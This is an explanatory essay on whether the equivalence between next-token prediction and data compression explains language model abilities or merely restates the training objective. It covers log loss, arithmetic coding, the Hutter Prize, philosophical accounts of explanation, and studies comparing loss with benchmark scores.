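# Does compression explain what language models do, or only restate how they are trained?

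## How predicting text is the same task as compressing it

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Developers train a model by running it over an enormous amount of text, comparing its probabilities with what came next, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) so that the actual continuation gets a higher probability. A data compression program, such as zip, rewrites a file in fewer bits, from which a second program can restore the original. According to information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, you can turn a good predictor of some text into a good compressor of that text, and a good compressor into a good predictor.

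Some researchers and writers use this connection to explain how language models behave. Their view, the compression account, is that models cope with new text, reason, and state falsehoods with confidence because they are compressors. Critics raise the restatement objection, which is that "the model compresses text" is another way to write "developers trained the model to predict the next token", so it explains nothing that the training objective had left unexplained. Neither side disputes the mathematics, but it proves less than popular descriptions of it suggest.

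### Tokens, log loss and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. At each point in a text the model outputs a probability q for every token on the list, and these add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

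q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

To score the model on one token, take the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and then minus the logarithm of that probability, to base 2. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, 1/1024 costs 10, and certainty costs nothing. The average over a text is the log loss:

log loss = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) bits per token

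If a model gives the four tokens "The", "ship", "sank" and a full stop probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits, a log loss of 1.75 bits per token. A better model might give "ship" 1/2 and "sank" 1/4, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits. As Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip*, doubling the probability of the right token always reduces the total by exactly one bit. A model that gives the right token a probability of zero has an infinite loss, so a usable model has to give every token a nonzero probability.

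Engineers usually compute the loss with natural logarithms, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. Models also split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not comparable. To correct for this, *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) follows the common practice of dividing the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the raw text. By this measure, uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

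So far "bits" is only a name for a score. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) is what makes it a number of actual zeros and ones. Shannon imagined a source that produces symbols with known probabilities P, and defined its entropy as the average of the same logarithmic cost under those true probabilities:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

One of Shannon's examples is a source that prints the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 7/4 bits per letter. We can encode A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a string of them in only one way. Their average length is 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 3 = 7/4 bits, which equals the entropy. By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code (one from which the receiver recovers the original exactly) can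 average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy, but codes for long enough blocks of symbols can get as close to it as we like.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so a real code has to use a model's probabilities Q in their place. The average cost is then the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

The cross-entropy is never below the entropy, and the two are equal only when Q matches P. For Shannon's four letters, a model that gives each letter a probability of 1/4 uses 2 bits per letter, which is 0.25 bits more than the entropy. A model that reverses the probabilities, giving D 1/2 and A 1/8, uses 2.625 bits per letter, which is worse than having no model and using 2 bits for every letter.

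Training reduces the log loss on a sample of text, which is an estimate of the cross-entropy per token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that the standard way to train language models uses "a maximum-compression objective". This is literally true, whether or not the developers had compression in mind.

### Arithmetic coding

A code with a separate codeword for each token wastes space. A token with probability 0.9 ought to cost 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco published independently in 1976, avoids the waste by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1. It goes like this:

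1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Run the model on the text so far. Cut the current interval into one piece for each possible next token, in an agreed order, and make each piece's share of the interval equal to the token's probability.
3. Keep the piece that belongs to the actual next token and drop the rest. Go back to step 2 until the text ends.
4. Write down the shortest string of binary digits that picks out the final interval.

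In the ship example, suppose the agreed order gives "The" the lower half of the first interval, "ship" the third quarter of that half, "sank" the first eighth of that quarter, and the full stop the upper half of that eighth.

| Token | Probability | Interval after this token | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ship | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| sank | 1/8 | 16/64 to 17/64 | 1/64 |
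| . | 1/2 | 33/128 to 34/128 | 1/128 |

In binary, 33/128 is 0.0100001, and every number that begins with those seven digits lies inside the final interval. The compressed text is therefore 0100001, which is seven bits long, as predicted from the log loss. The width of the final interval is the probability of the whole text, 1/128. The more probable a text is, the wider its final interval and the fewer digits it takes to locate.

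These probabilities are all powers of one half, so each token gets its own whole digits (0, then 10, then 000, then 1). Usually tokens share digits. For example, ten tokens in a row at probability 0.9 shrink the interval to about 0.35 of its original width, so encoding all ten takes about one and a half bits.

The receiver needs the same model as the sender. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoding procedure. The decoder starts with the interval between 0 and 1, runs the model, divides the interval as the sender did, and finds the piece that contains the received number. That piece gives the first token. The decoder adds the token to the context, runs the model again, and repeats the process until it reaches the text length supplied by the sender. The sender never transmits its predictions,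 since both machines compute the same ones. The predictions must match exactly because a small difference in rounding can move a boundary and garble everything after it.

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a human version of this arrangement. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 letters right on the first attempt. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash and kept the others. This loses no information, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could fill in every dash. Two copies of a language model can play the roles of the guesser and the twin. From experiments of this kind, Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter when the guesser can see up to a hundred letters of context.

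With exact arithmetic, arithmetic coding produces a code less than two bits longer than the ideal length for a text, −log₂ q of that text. Rounding in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic adds a negligible amount, as Delétang and colleagues note. Shannon's 1948 proof contained a close relative of the method, with an overhead of under one bit. It lists all possible messages of a given length in order of probability, adds up the probabilities of those that precede the message being encoded, and writes the sum as a binary fraction. For any text of useful length, that list is too long to be practical. Arithmetic coding doesn't need the list because it finds the text's interval one token at a time.

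### From a compressor back to a predictor

The conversion also works in the other direction, and the compressor need not have any probabilities in it. Suppose a lossless compressor turns a text x into ℓ(x) bits. Define the probability of the text as

q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x))

so that a text with a 7-bit code gets a probability of 1/128. To predict the next token, compress the text so far, then compress it again with each candidate added, and compare:

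q(next token | text so far) = 2^(ℓ(text so far) − ℓ(text so far + next token))

If "sank" makes the file 3 bits longer and "sailed" makes it 5 bits longer, the compressor in effect predicts "sank" with probability 1/8 and "sailed" with probability 1/32. The Kraft inequality guarantees that when no codeword begins another, the values of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is a codeword's length in bits, add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to exactly one gives next-token predictions.

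Any compressor can be used to predict, but a poor compressor predicts poorly. Delétang and colleagues used two systems to complete a picture: gzip, a common file compressor that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave each system the first half of every row of pixels and had it generate the second half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier. This is partly because gzip saves space on whole repeated strings, so a procedure that looks only one byte ahead can miss a longer continuation that would compress well as a whole.

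### What the equivalence proves

The exact claim has a condition attached: sender and receiver already hold the same model, and nobody counts its size. Under that condition arithmetic coding writes any text x in at least −log₂ q(x) bits and in fewer than −log₂ q(x) + 2. Averaged over the texts that a source produces,

H(P, Q) ≤ expected code length < H(P, Q) + 2

where the cross-entropy is now that of whole texts. The two bits are for the message as a whole. On a thousand-token article that costs 3,000 bits they hardly matter. Any change that lowers a model's log loss on a text therefore shortens the code for that text correspondingly, and a ranking of models by their total loss on a text is also, give or take those two bits, a ranking by compressed size.

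The equivalence between prediction and compression is a theorem, so no behaviour of a language model could count as evidence for or against it. The theorem applies to a model's probabilities however they were produced. Suppose a text contains the line "347 × 28 = 9716". One network might give the answer a high probability because its parameters store that line, and another because it carries out the multiplication. If both assign the same probability, the answer has the same code length under each, so code length on a given text does not distinguish the two networks. Whether a model reasons, and how training brought it to its present loss, are questions about the inside of the network.

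Compression does not measure truth either. A model that gives a popular myth a probability matching how often people repeat it compresses their writing better than a model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct version. Shannon explicitly left meaning out, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

A short code for one text also doesn't guarantee a short code for the next. The inequality above applies to a particular source of texts, and if that source changes, so does the cross-entropy. Delétang and colleagues say there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compression rate leads to good samples, since small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. In practice, lower loss has often gone with better generation, but this is an observation that needs experiments to support it.

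### From Shannon to the Hutter Prize

Compression programs that predict the next symbol are decades older than today's language models. Arithmetic coding appeared in 1976, and in 1984 John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced prediction by partial matching. This method counts which characters have followed the last few characters earlier in the text, uses a shorter context when the longer one is new, and passes the resulting probabilities to an arithmetic coder. The later PAQ family of programs combined the predictions of many such models. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, offered prize money for the best lossless compression of 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. He reasoned that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, and that file size is easier to measure than intelligence. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins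 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, notes that the winners were modelling language by predicting the next token many years before the approach became fashionable.

In 2020 Hutter enlarged the contest to one gigabyte of text and a nominal 500,000 euros in prize money. An entry that beats the record by x per cent earns x per cent of the money, according to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. The top entry in the table of records on the prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is from Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. It is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the size of the original text, or 0.89 bits per byte. The eight awards listed there since 2006 total 37,895 euros.

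The prize's score includes the size of the decompression program and everything stored in it, and entries must stay within about 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours of running time. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* explains that because stored data counts toward the score, a program gains nothing by memorizing the answers. But this rule also excludes the large models in which most recent progress has happened. By the essay's calculation, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, and the contest supplies one gigabyte.

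With enough hardware, a compressor can use a large neural network without including its learned weights in the file. On the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses the same gigabyte of Wikipedia under looser limits, Tommy He reached 105,388,353 bytes with a neural network as the only predictor. The network has 163 million parameters, but the file contains only a small starting version of 4.33 megabytes. The full network learns while it compresses, and the decoder recreates the learned weights by repeating the same learning step by step. The entry ranked second when He submitted it in September 2026. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reports that it needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week, and that a dozen hybrid compressors, none of which relies on a neural network alone, can beat its score.

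### Five meanings of "compression"

Whether the model is free or counted can change the result beyond recognition. Greene compressed a megabyte of news articles from 2026 with gzip, at 3.03 bits per byte, and with Qwen3-0.6B, a small Chinese language model released the year before, at 0.80. Then Greene added the model's 600 megabytes of weights to the bill, and its figure rose to 4,801 bits per byte, 600 times the size of the uncompressed text. Both figures are correct. They measure different things, and arguments about language models use the word "compression" for at least five:

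- Code length with the model free: the bits needed to write down a text when the receiver already has the model.
- Description length: the bits needed for the model plus the bits needed for the data given the model.
- Lossy storage under a memory budget: what happens when a model's parameters can hold only so many bits about a set of facts, and the facts contain more. Rate-distortion theory, which also goes back to Shannon, gives the least error possible for a given number of bits.
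- Information discarded inside the network: as a text passes through a model's layers, the numbers that represent it may keep some features of the input and lose others.
- Shortest program: the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it in general, and it belongs to the theory of ideal prediction known as Solomonoff induction.

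The size of a text after lossy compression means little without a measure of how much of its meaning survived. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite chatbot answers more briefly before encoding them, and got them down to about 3% of their original size. Lossless coding with a language model gets Wikipedia text down to about 10%.

Engineers also use "compression" to mean storing a model's weights at lower precision, shortening a long prompt, or training a model to write out less of its reasoning. These techniques are meant to save memory and computing time, not to explain why models behave as they do.

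Only one of the five meanings of compression, the code length of a text excluding the bits needed to describe the model, is the same quantity as log loss. Two models with identical log loss on a text can differ a hundredfold in size, hold different amounts of information about the same facts, and keep different features of their input from layer to layer. The shortest program that outputs the text is a property of the text, whatever model anyone trains on it. A claim about any of these other quantities could therefore be false of a model with excellent log loss.

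## When describing training as compression adds an explanation

Supporters of the compression account use it to explain why language models generalize, reason and hallucinate. They argue that models generalize because the only way to shorten a huge body of text is to find regularities in it, and those regularities carry over to new text. On their account, models reason because some text can be predicted only by working out what follows from earlier statements, and they hallucinate because a network with limited capacity keeps the gist of its training text, loses many of the details, and fills the gaps with something plausible.

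Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells one of his examples, in which a model needs some grasp of who lied and why to predict the end of a detective story. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which applies a neural network to reasoning puzzles, goes further and treats compression and intelligence as equivalent because the best possible predictor is also the best possible compressor. That holds for Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't settle how closely a real network resembles that uncomputable ideal.

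In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang coined the slogan for the pessimistic half, the "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding fine detail. Lin (2026) observes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the phrase began as a limited analogy, but people now repeat it as a general account of what models are.

### The restatement objection

Critics reply that none of this goes beyond the training objective. Written out, their argument has three premises:

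1. Minimizing log loss is the same thing as minimizing code length.
2. Equivalent descriptions have the same consequences.
3. An explanation must have consequences that the thing explained does not already contain.

Therefore, the critics conclude, the compression account explains nothing.

The conclusion is too strong. Supporters of the compression account want to explain generalization, reasoning and hallucination, not log loss itself. You could not deduce these from the formula for log loss, just as you could not deduce that a model trained on it would solve algebra problems. At most, the premises could establish that the compression account explains no more than the training objective does.

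If the critics are right, saying that a model reasons because it compresses only repeats what everyone already knew, that it reasons because developers trained it to predict text. That would be a serious criticism, because the claim sounds like a discovery.

### Where log loss and code length come apart

Minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing code length only if the code length excludes the description of the model. Queloz and Beckmann write the description length of data D under a model M as L(M) + L(D | M), and log loss covers only the second term. Delétang and colleagues use "compression" both with and without the first term. Early in their paper they equate ordinary training with maximum compression, but in their conclusion they recommend the compression view because it "takes the model size into account, unlike the log-loss objective".

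"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports measurements in which counting a model's weights as part of the compressed size reverses the ranking of two models. Without the weights, Chinchilla 70B compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, and a small transformer (the standard network design for language models) with 3.2 million parameters compresses it to 17.0%. With the weights included, the figures are about 14,000% for Chinchilla and 17.7% for the small transformer.

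It also matters which text the code length refers to. Delétang and colleagues write that "a model that compresses well generalizes well". If the code length leaves out the bits needed to describe the model, this is true by definition for new text, because a short code for new text is low loss on new text, which is what generalizing means for a text predictor. With those bits still left out, the claim is false for training text, since a large enough network could memorize that text word for word, compress it to almost nothing, and be useless on anything else. Evidence could support or overturn the claim only if the code length includes the model's own bits.

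So the objection that compression only restates how language models are trained is correct when "compression" means code length that leaves out the bits needed to describe the model. It doesn't apply to claims that use the word in any other sense.

### What an equivalent description can add

Two descriptions with the same logical consequences can still differ in what they are useful for. Queloz and Beckmann borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logic textbooks use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that they can all be defined using one connective, written A ↑ B and read "not both A and B". Sheffer's notation can express everything the textbook notation can, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), which is hard to reason with. But someone studying logic itself learns from it that one connective is enough, which is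 hard to see from the textbook notation.

Describing training as compression has similarly helped suggest experiments. If you think of a language model as a predictor of text, you have little reason to measure its loss on photographs. Delétang and colleagues thought of it as a compressor, and ran Chinchilla 70B on small patches of grayscale images. Although the model was trained on text, it compressed the patches to less than half their raw size, while PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. This result could be reported entirely in terms of log loss, but the idea for the experiment came from describing the model as a compressor.

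Equivalent descriptions have the same consequences, but one can lead researchers to better experiments than another. This is a modest point in favour of the compression account, but it doesn't show that the account explains why models reason.

### Three views of explanation

Whether an explanation has to bring new consequences depends on what explanations are for, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

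Philip Kitcher argued in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that explaining means deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. By this standard, the compression account could explain something without predicting anything new, by bringing generalization, reasoning and hallucination under one pattern. But Kitcher also required the pattern to be stringent, so that it doesn't fit everything. He rejected patterns such as this one: God wants it to be the case that p; whatever God wants to be the case is the case; therefore p. Any statement can replace p. Loose versions of the compression account have the same fault. If a model solves a new problem, a supporter can say that compression extracted the rule. If the model invents a citation, the supporter can say that compression discarded the detail. Unless the supporter can say in advance which result to expect, the pattern fits any answer the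 model could give.

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) proposes that you understand something, roughly, to the extent that you can generate useful information about it from a short description. By this standard, thinking of models as compressors helps researchers understand them if it lets researchers derive more about models from less. Using "compression" only as a synonym for "low log loss" doesn't do this, but the theorems about compression might. For example, a researcher who can apply rate-distortion theory doesn't need a separate fact for every size of memory. But the theory applies only if the model's storage is limited in the way the theorem assumes, which is a separate claim from how low its loss is.

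James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to intervention. Roughly, X helps to explain Y if changing X, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y. Code length, not counting the bits needed to describe the model, is the same quantity as log loss, so nobody can change one without changing the other. If lowering that quantity makes models more capable, it is a cause of their abilities, and it is the same cause whichever name we use. Model size and the number of bits the parameters hold about some set of facts are different quantities, which an experimenter can at least try to change while holding loss fixed.

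I find no way to make the bare claim "it reasons because it compresses" meet Woodward's standard for explanation, and it meets Kitcher's and Wilkenfeld's standards only with additions.

### gzip as a hard case

gzip is a problem for anyone who thinks that being a compressor is enough. The conversion from code lengths to probabilities turns it into a text generator, and Delétang and colleagues had it continue text and audio as well as pictures. Yet it doesn't reason. Ask it to continue "347 × 28 =" and the cheapest continuations are those that copy something from the last 32 kilobytes, which is as far back as gzip looks. It has no procedure for multiplying, so it will produce the right answer only if the answer is already there, or by luck.

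If reasoning comes only with good compression, gzip is not a counterexample, because it compresses poorly. It reduces the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size, about four times the size that Chinchilla 70B reaches. But this changes the claim to one about log loss, that ability rises as code length falls.

Calling a model a good compressor also requires saying which data it compresses well. Delétang and colleagues trained their 3.2-million-parameter transformer on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. When the transformer and gzip both work on 2,048-byte pieces, the transformer compresses the whole file to 17.0% of its original size, and gzip compresses it to 48.1%. But the transformer more than doubles the size of images and recorded speech, while gzip shrinks both.

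Queloz and Beckmann answer the gzip objection differently. They think even gzip exploits some real structure, namely repeated strings and symbol frequencies, and that we should ask what structure any given compressor exploits. They compare the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next month. They conclude, "Compression alone underdetermines what is understood." A language model might likewise save bits by exploiting word frequencies, English grammar, or facts about the world that the text describes, and its code length on a text doesn't show how much each contributes.

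A defender of the compression account can reply that, over a long enough run of new observations, Kepler's laws would compress the data much better than the stenographer would, so steady pressure towards shorter codes should favour the deeper structure. This is plausible, but it depends on what training finds at the losses models actually reach, which the equivalence theorem can't determine.

### The Redescription Fallacy

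The opposite inference, that a language model cannot reason because it only compresses text or only predicts tokens, is just as bad. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy, which is denying that a system has some capacity merely because its workings can be described in less abstract and less flattering terms. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not reason because it is only a collection of firing neurons. To make the inference valid, a critic needs evidence that a system of the kind described could not have the capacity. "Predicts the next token" is not such evidence, since it is equally true of a network that looks up the product of two numbers and one that calculates it.

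Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, show that the deflationary description leaves out what a model has learned. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model would do well on pitchers of the 1970s and badly on how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what that model learned. Replacing "predicts" with "compresses" doesn't help, because both models compress too.

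Grzankowski and colleagues draw a parallel with the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. Genes assemble organisms, as next-token prediction assembles paragraphs, but biologists who looked only at genes missed how genomes and organisms are organized, which they needed to know to explain how genomes and organisms evolve and develop.

Two steps connect a model's training objective to its abilities, and both "it compresses, so it reasons" and "it only compresses, so it can't reason" leave them out. First, training reduces the log loss until it reaches a solution, a particular setting of the parameters. Second, the network with those parameters carries out some computation, its mechanism, whenever it runs. If many solutions have the same loss and some work better than others, we can't tell from the loss alone what a model can do.

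### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge list its builders wrote in advance. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good its replies. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to a lookup table for language.

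Liu and colleagues used artificial languages, for which they could calculate the true probability of every token and therefore the lowest loss any model could reach. In one language, built from a randomly generated grammar, the lowest possible loss is 3.196. The models learned to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Liu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the numbers a network computes internally for that sentence.

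They compared a normal transformer with 235 million parameters, a second transformer with an extra training objective designed to worsen the classifier's results without raising the loss, and a "lookup table" that represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Task A, % correct | Task B, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
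| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising during training after the loss levelled off, and that larger networks did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss.

These differences correlated with flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, the normal transformer scored 55.7% and the sabotaged one 50.2%, and by the study's measure the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the sabotaged model's parameters. Liu and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss.

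They also studied a toy language made up only of opening and closing brackets in equal numbers. One network can restore a missing bracket by using two neurons to count the surplus of one kind over the other. Another uses many random features that in effect memorize the sentences. Both always restore the right bracket, but the counting solution is flatter, and its count still works on strings that break the rules of the language.

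Models that all reach the lowest possible loss give the same probabilities, so they are interchangeable for generating text. Their differences appear only when someone trains a classifier on their internals or trains them further. Models of real text never reach that loss. Their loss is an average over many kinds of token, so two models with the same loss can be better at predicting different kinds.

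Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues found such a difference in language models of up to 8 billion parameters (*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, 2024). Their method, MIDAS, starts with a shallow network and deepens it in stages, each time inserting a copy of its middle layers. They compared it with ordinary training on the same data. At 8 billion parameters, the ordinary model had a loss of 1.841 and solved 34.9% of math word problems. The MIDAS model had a slightly worse loss, 1.844, but solved 43.1%. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap between them is about four bits per thousand tokens. On questions that a model must answer from memory, the two models scored nearly the same, 21.1% and 21.8%.

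Growing a network in stages is not enough to produce the effect. An older method copies the last layers instead of the middle ones, which MIDAS copies. One model grown with the older method at the smallest size reached a loss of 2.024 and solved 17.3% of the word problems. A MIDAS model with nearly the same loss, 2.028, solved 30.3%.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for looped models, which run the same layers several times. At equal loss, they do better than ordinary models on math word problems, while scores on memory tasks follow the loss closely. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Lower loss usually went with higher accuracy after further training on reasoning tasks, but in three of the five groups of models it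 sometimes went with lower accuracy.

Other researchers think a model's loss determines nearly everything about what it can do. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on its training data relates to its loss on other data and tasks. They found that the choice of training data determines this relation, and that model size, training settings and even the network's basic design generally have limited impact. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the stronger claim that among models trained on the same data, equal perplexity (log loss on a different scale) means equal capabilities. They assume this in their own work without testing it again.

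If the correspondence between loss and ability were exact, no other quantity could explain why one of two models trained on the same data is more capable, and the restatement objection would hold for all such comparisons. The MIDAS results are hard to reconcile with an exact correspondence, since the data was the same and the gap on word problems was eight points or more at each size. They are compatible with a looser one, in which loss can be a good guide to average ability across the models that people usually train and still fail to reflect large differences on particular tasks.

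### The four tests

Because ability can vary while loss stays put, there is something left for a compression claim to explain. Whether a given claim does explain it depends on four questions:

1. **Does the claim use a quantity that log loss does not fix?** Code length with the model free fails here. Description length, memory budgets and the information kept inside a network all pass.
2. **Does it rule out an outcome?** "Compression makes models keep what matters" excludes nothing until someone specifies, before looking, what matters.
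3. **Has anyone varied that quantity while holding log loss, or data frequency, fixed?** Data frequency is how often the relevant fact or pattern occurs in the training text. If a model gets common facts right and garbles rare ones, a shortage of storage might be responsible, but so might the extra practice on common facts. An experiment has to separate the two.
4. **Does it predict better than its rivals?** The rivals include log loss itself, along with model size, the mix of training data and the way the network was built.

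Flatness is a useful test case. Liu and colleagues don't present it as a claim about compression, but it could become one, because a flat solution tolerates coarser rounding of its parameters and so may take fewer bits to write down. Networks with the same loss can differ in flatness, as the bracket networks show. The claim is also testable, since it would be in doubt if sharper solutions regularly did better at equal loss.

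It does only fairly well on the third test. Liu and colleagues compared flatter and sharper models at equal loss, but they changed flatness by changing the training method, the training time or the model's size, any of which could affect accuracy in some other way. The clearest example is the sabotaged transformer. It was trained with an extra objective that directly targeted the classifier's results, so the sharp curvature may be a side effect of the damage rather than its cause. Showing that flatness predicts better than these other factors would require changing flatness while keeping the rest of the training the same.

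## Compression measures and benchmark scores

Two groups of researchers have reported that language models that compress better also score better on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. The groups measured compression differently. One used code length without counting the bits needed to describe the model, so its measure is equivalent to log loss. The other measured how much information about the input the network retains, which log loss does not determine. The first result is much better established, but only the second could show that compression explains something log loss does not.

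### Bits per character and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 31 publicly available models: 19 general-purpose, nine specialized in code and three specialized in mathematics. For each of three areas, they collected between 98 and 131 million characters of text and calculated how many bits per character each model would need to encode it. They then compared these figures with the models' average scores on benchmarks in the same area.

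| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Models | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | 28 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | 19 | −0.953 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. The sign is negative because models that compressed text into fewer bits tended to score higher. On the knowledge benchmarks, scores rose by about 1.4 points for each drop of 0.01 bits per character, and were typically about 2 points off the line.

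Huang and colleagues tested only base models, because the later training that turns a model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting arbitrary text. They also gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens. A model predicts text better when it can look further back, but the benchmark questions were too short for a longer window to help. Longer windows would therefore have improved some models' compression without improving their scores.

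Finally, they used the newest text they could get, to reduce the chance that a model had seen it in training. The web pages and papers came from September and October 2023 and the code from June to September. Some models may still have seen some of the text, because a web crawl picks up old pages along with new ones, and some of the models, such as Jamba and StarCoder2, came out in 2024.

### The same result in terms of log loss

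If a text X has T characters, and a model splits it into N tokens, then

bits per character = −log₂ q(X) / T = (N / T) · log loss per token

A model with a log loss of 2.4 bits per token, on text that averages four characters per token, would need 0.6 bits per character to encode that text. Researchers can calculate this number from the loss without producing a compressed file. Huang and colleagues point out that it equals the model's loss per character, apart from the base of the logarithm.

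The restatement objection is right about the study's finding, because we can state it without mentioning compression or changing any of the numbers. The restated finding is that models with a lower log loss per character on recent text get higher benchmark scores, and that the relation is nearly linear.

The result is still informative, because no theorem relates loss on web pages to the share of exam questions a model gets right. Scores could have stayed flat and then jumped as loss fell, or each family of models could have had its own line. Most earlier studies had compared versions of a single model, or models from one series with the same tokenizer and training data. Huang and colleagues found a common line for models with different tokenizers, data and designs. It even fitted Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token, and Jamba, which combines transformer layers with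 another kind of layer.

Some of their mathematics results show how far the relation can be trusted:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bits per character | Average score, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0.443 | 35.0 |
| Llama 1 65B | 65 | 0.441 | 34.9 |
| Llemma 7B | 7 | 0.431 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 | 0.430 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 0.429 | 40.4 |

Mistral 7B and Llama 1 65B have almost the same loss and score, although Llama 1 65B is nine times the size, so loss predicts their scores better than size does. But the last three models also have almost the same loss, and their scores differ by up to 9.5 points. Llemma, which specializes in mathematics, may have learned the style of mathematics papers better than it learned to solve problems.

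The correlation also depends on which text the models compress. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, it was much weaker. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. We would expect this if the training data affects both compression and benchmark scores. A developer who adds mathematics to the training data will probably lower the model's loss on mathematics papers and raise its mathematics scores, and we can't tell from the correlation whether the lower loss caused the higher scores.

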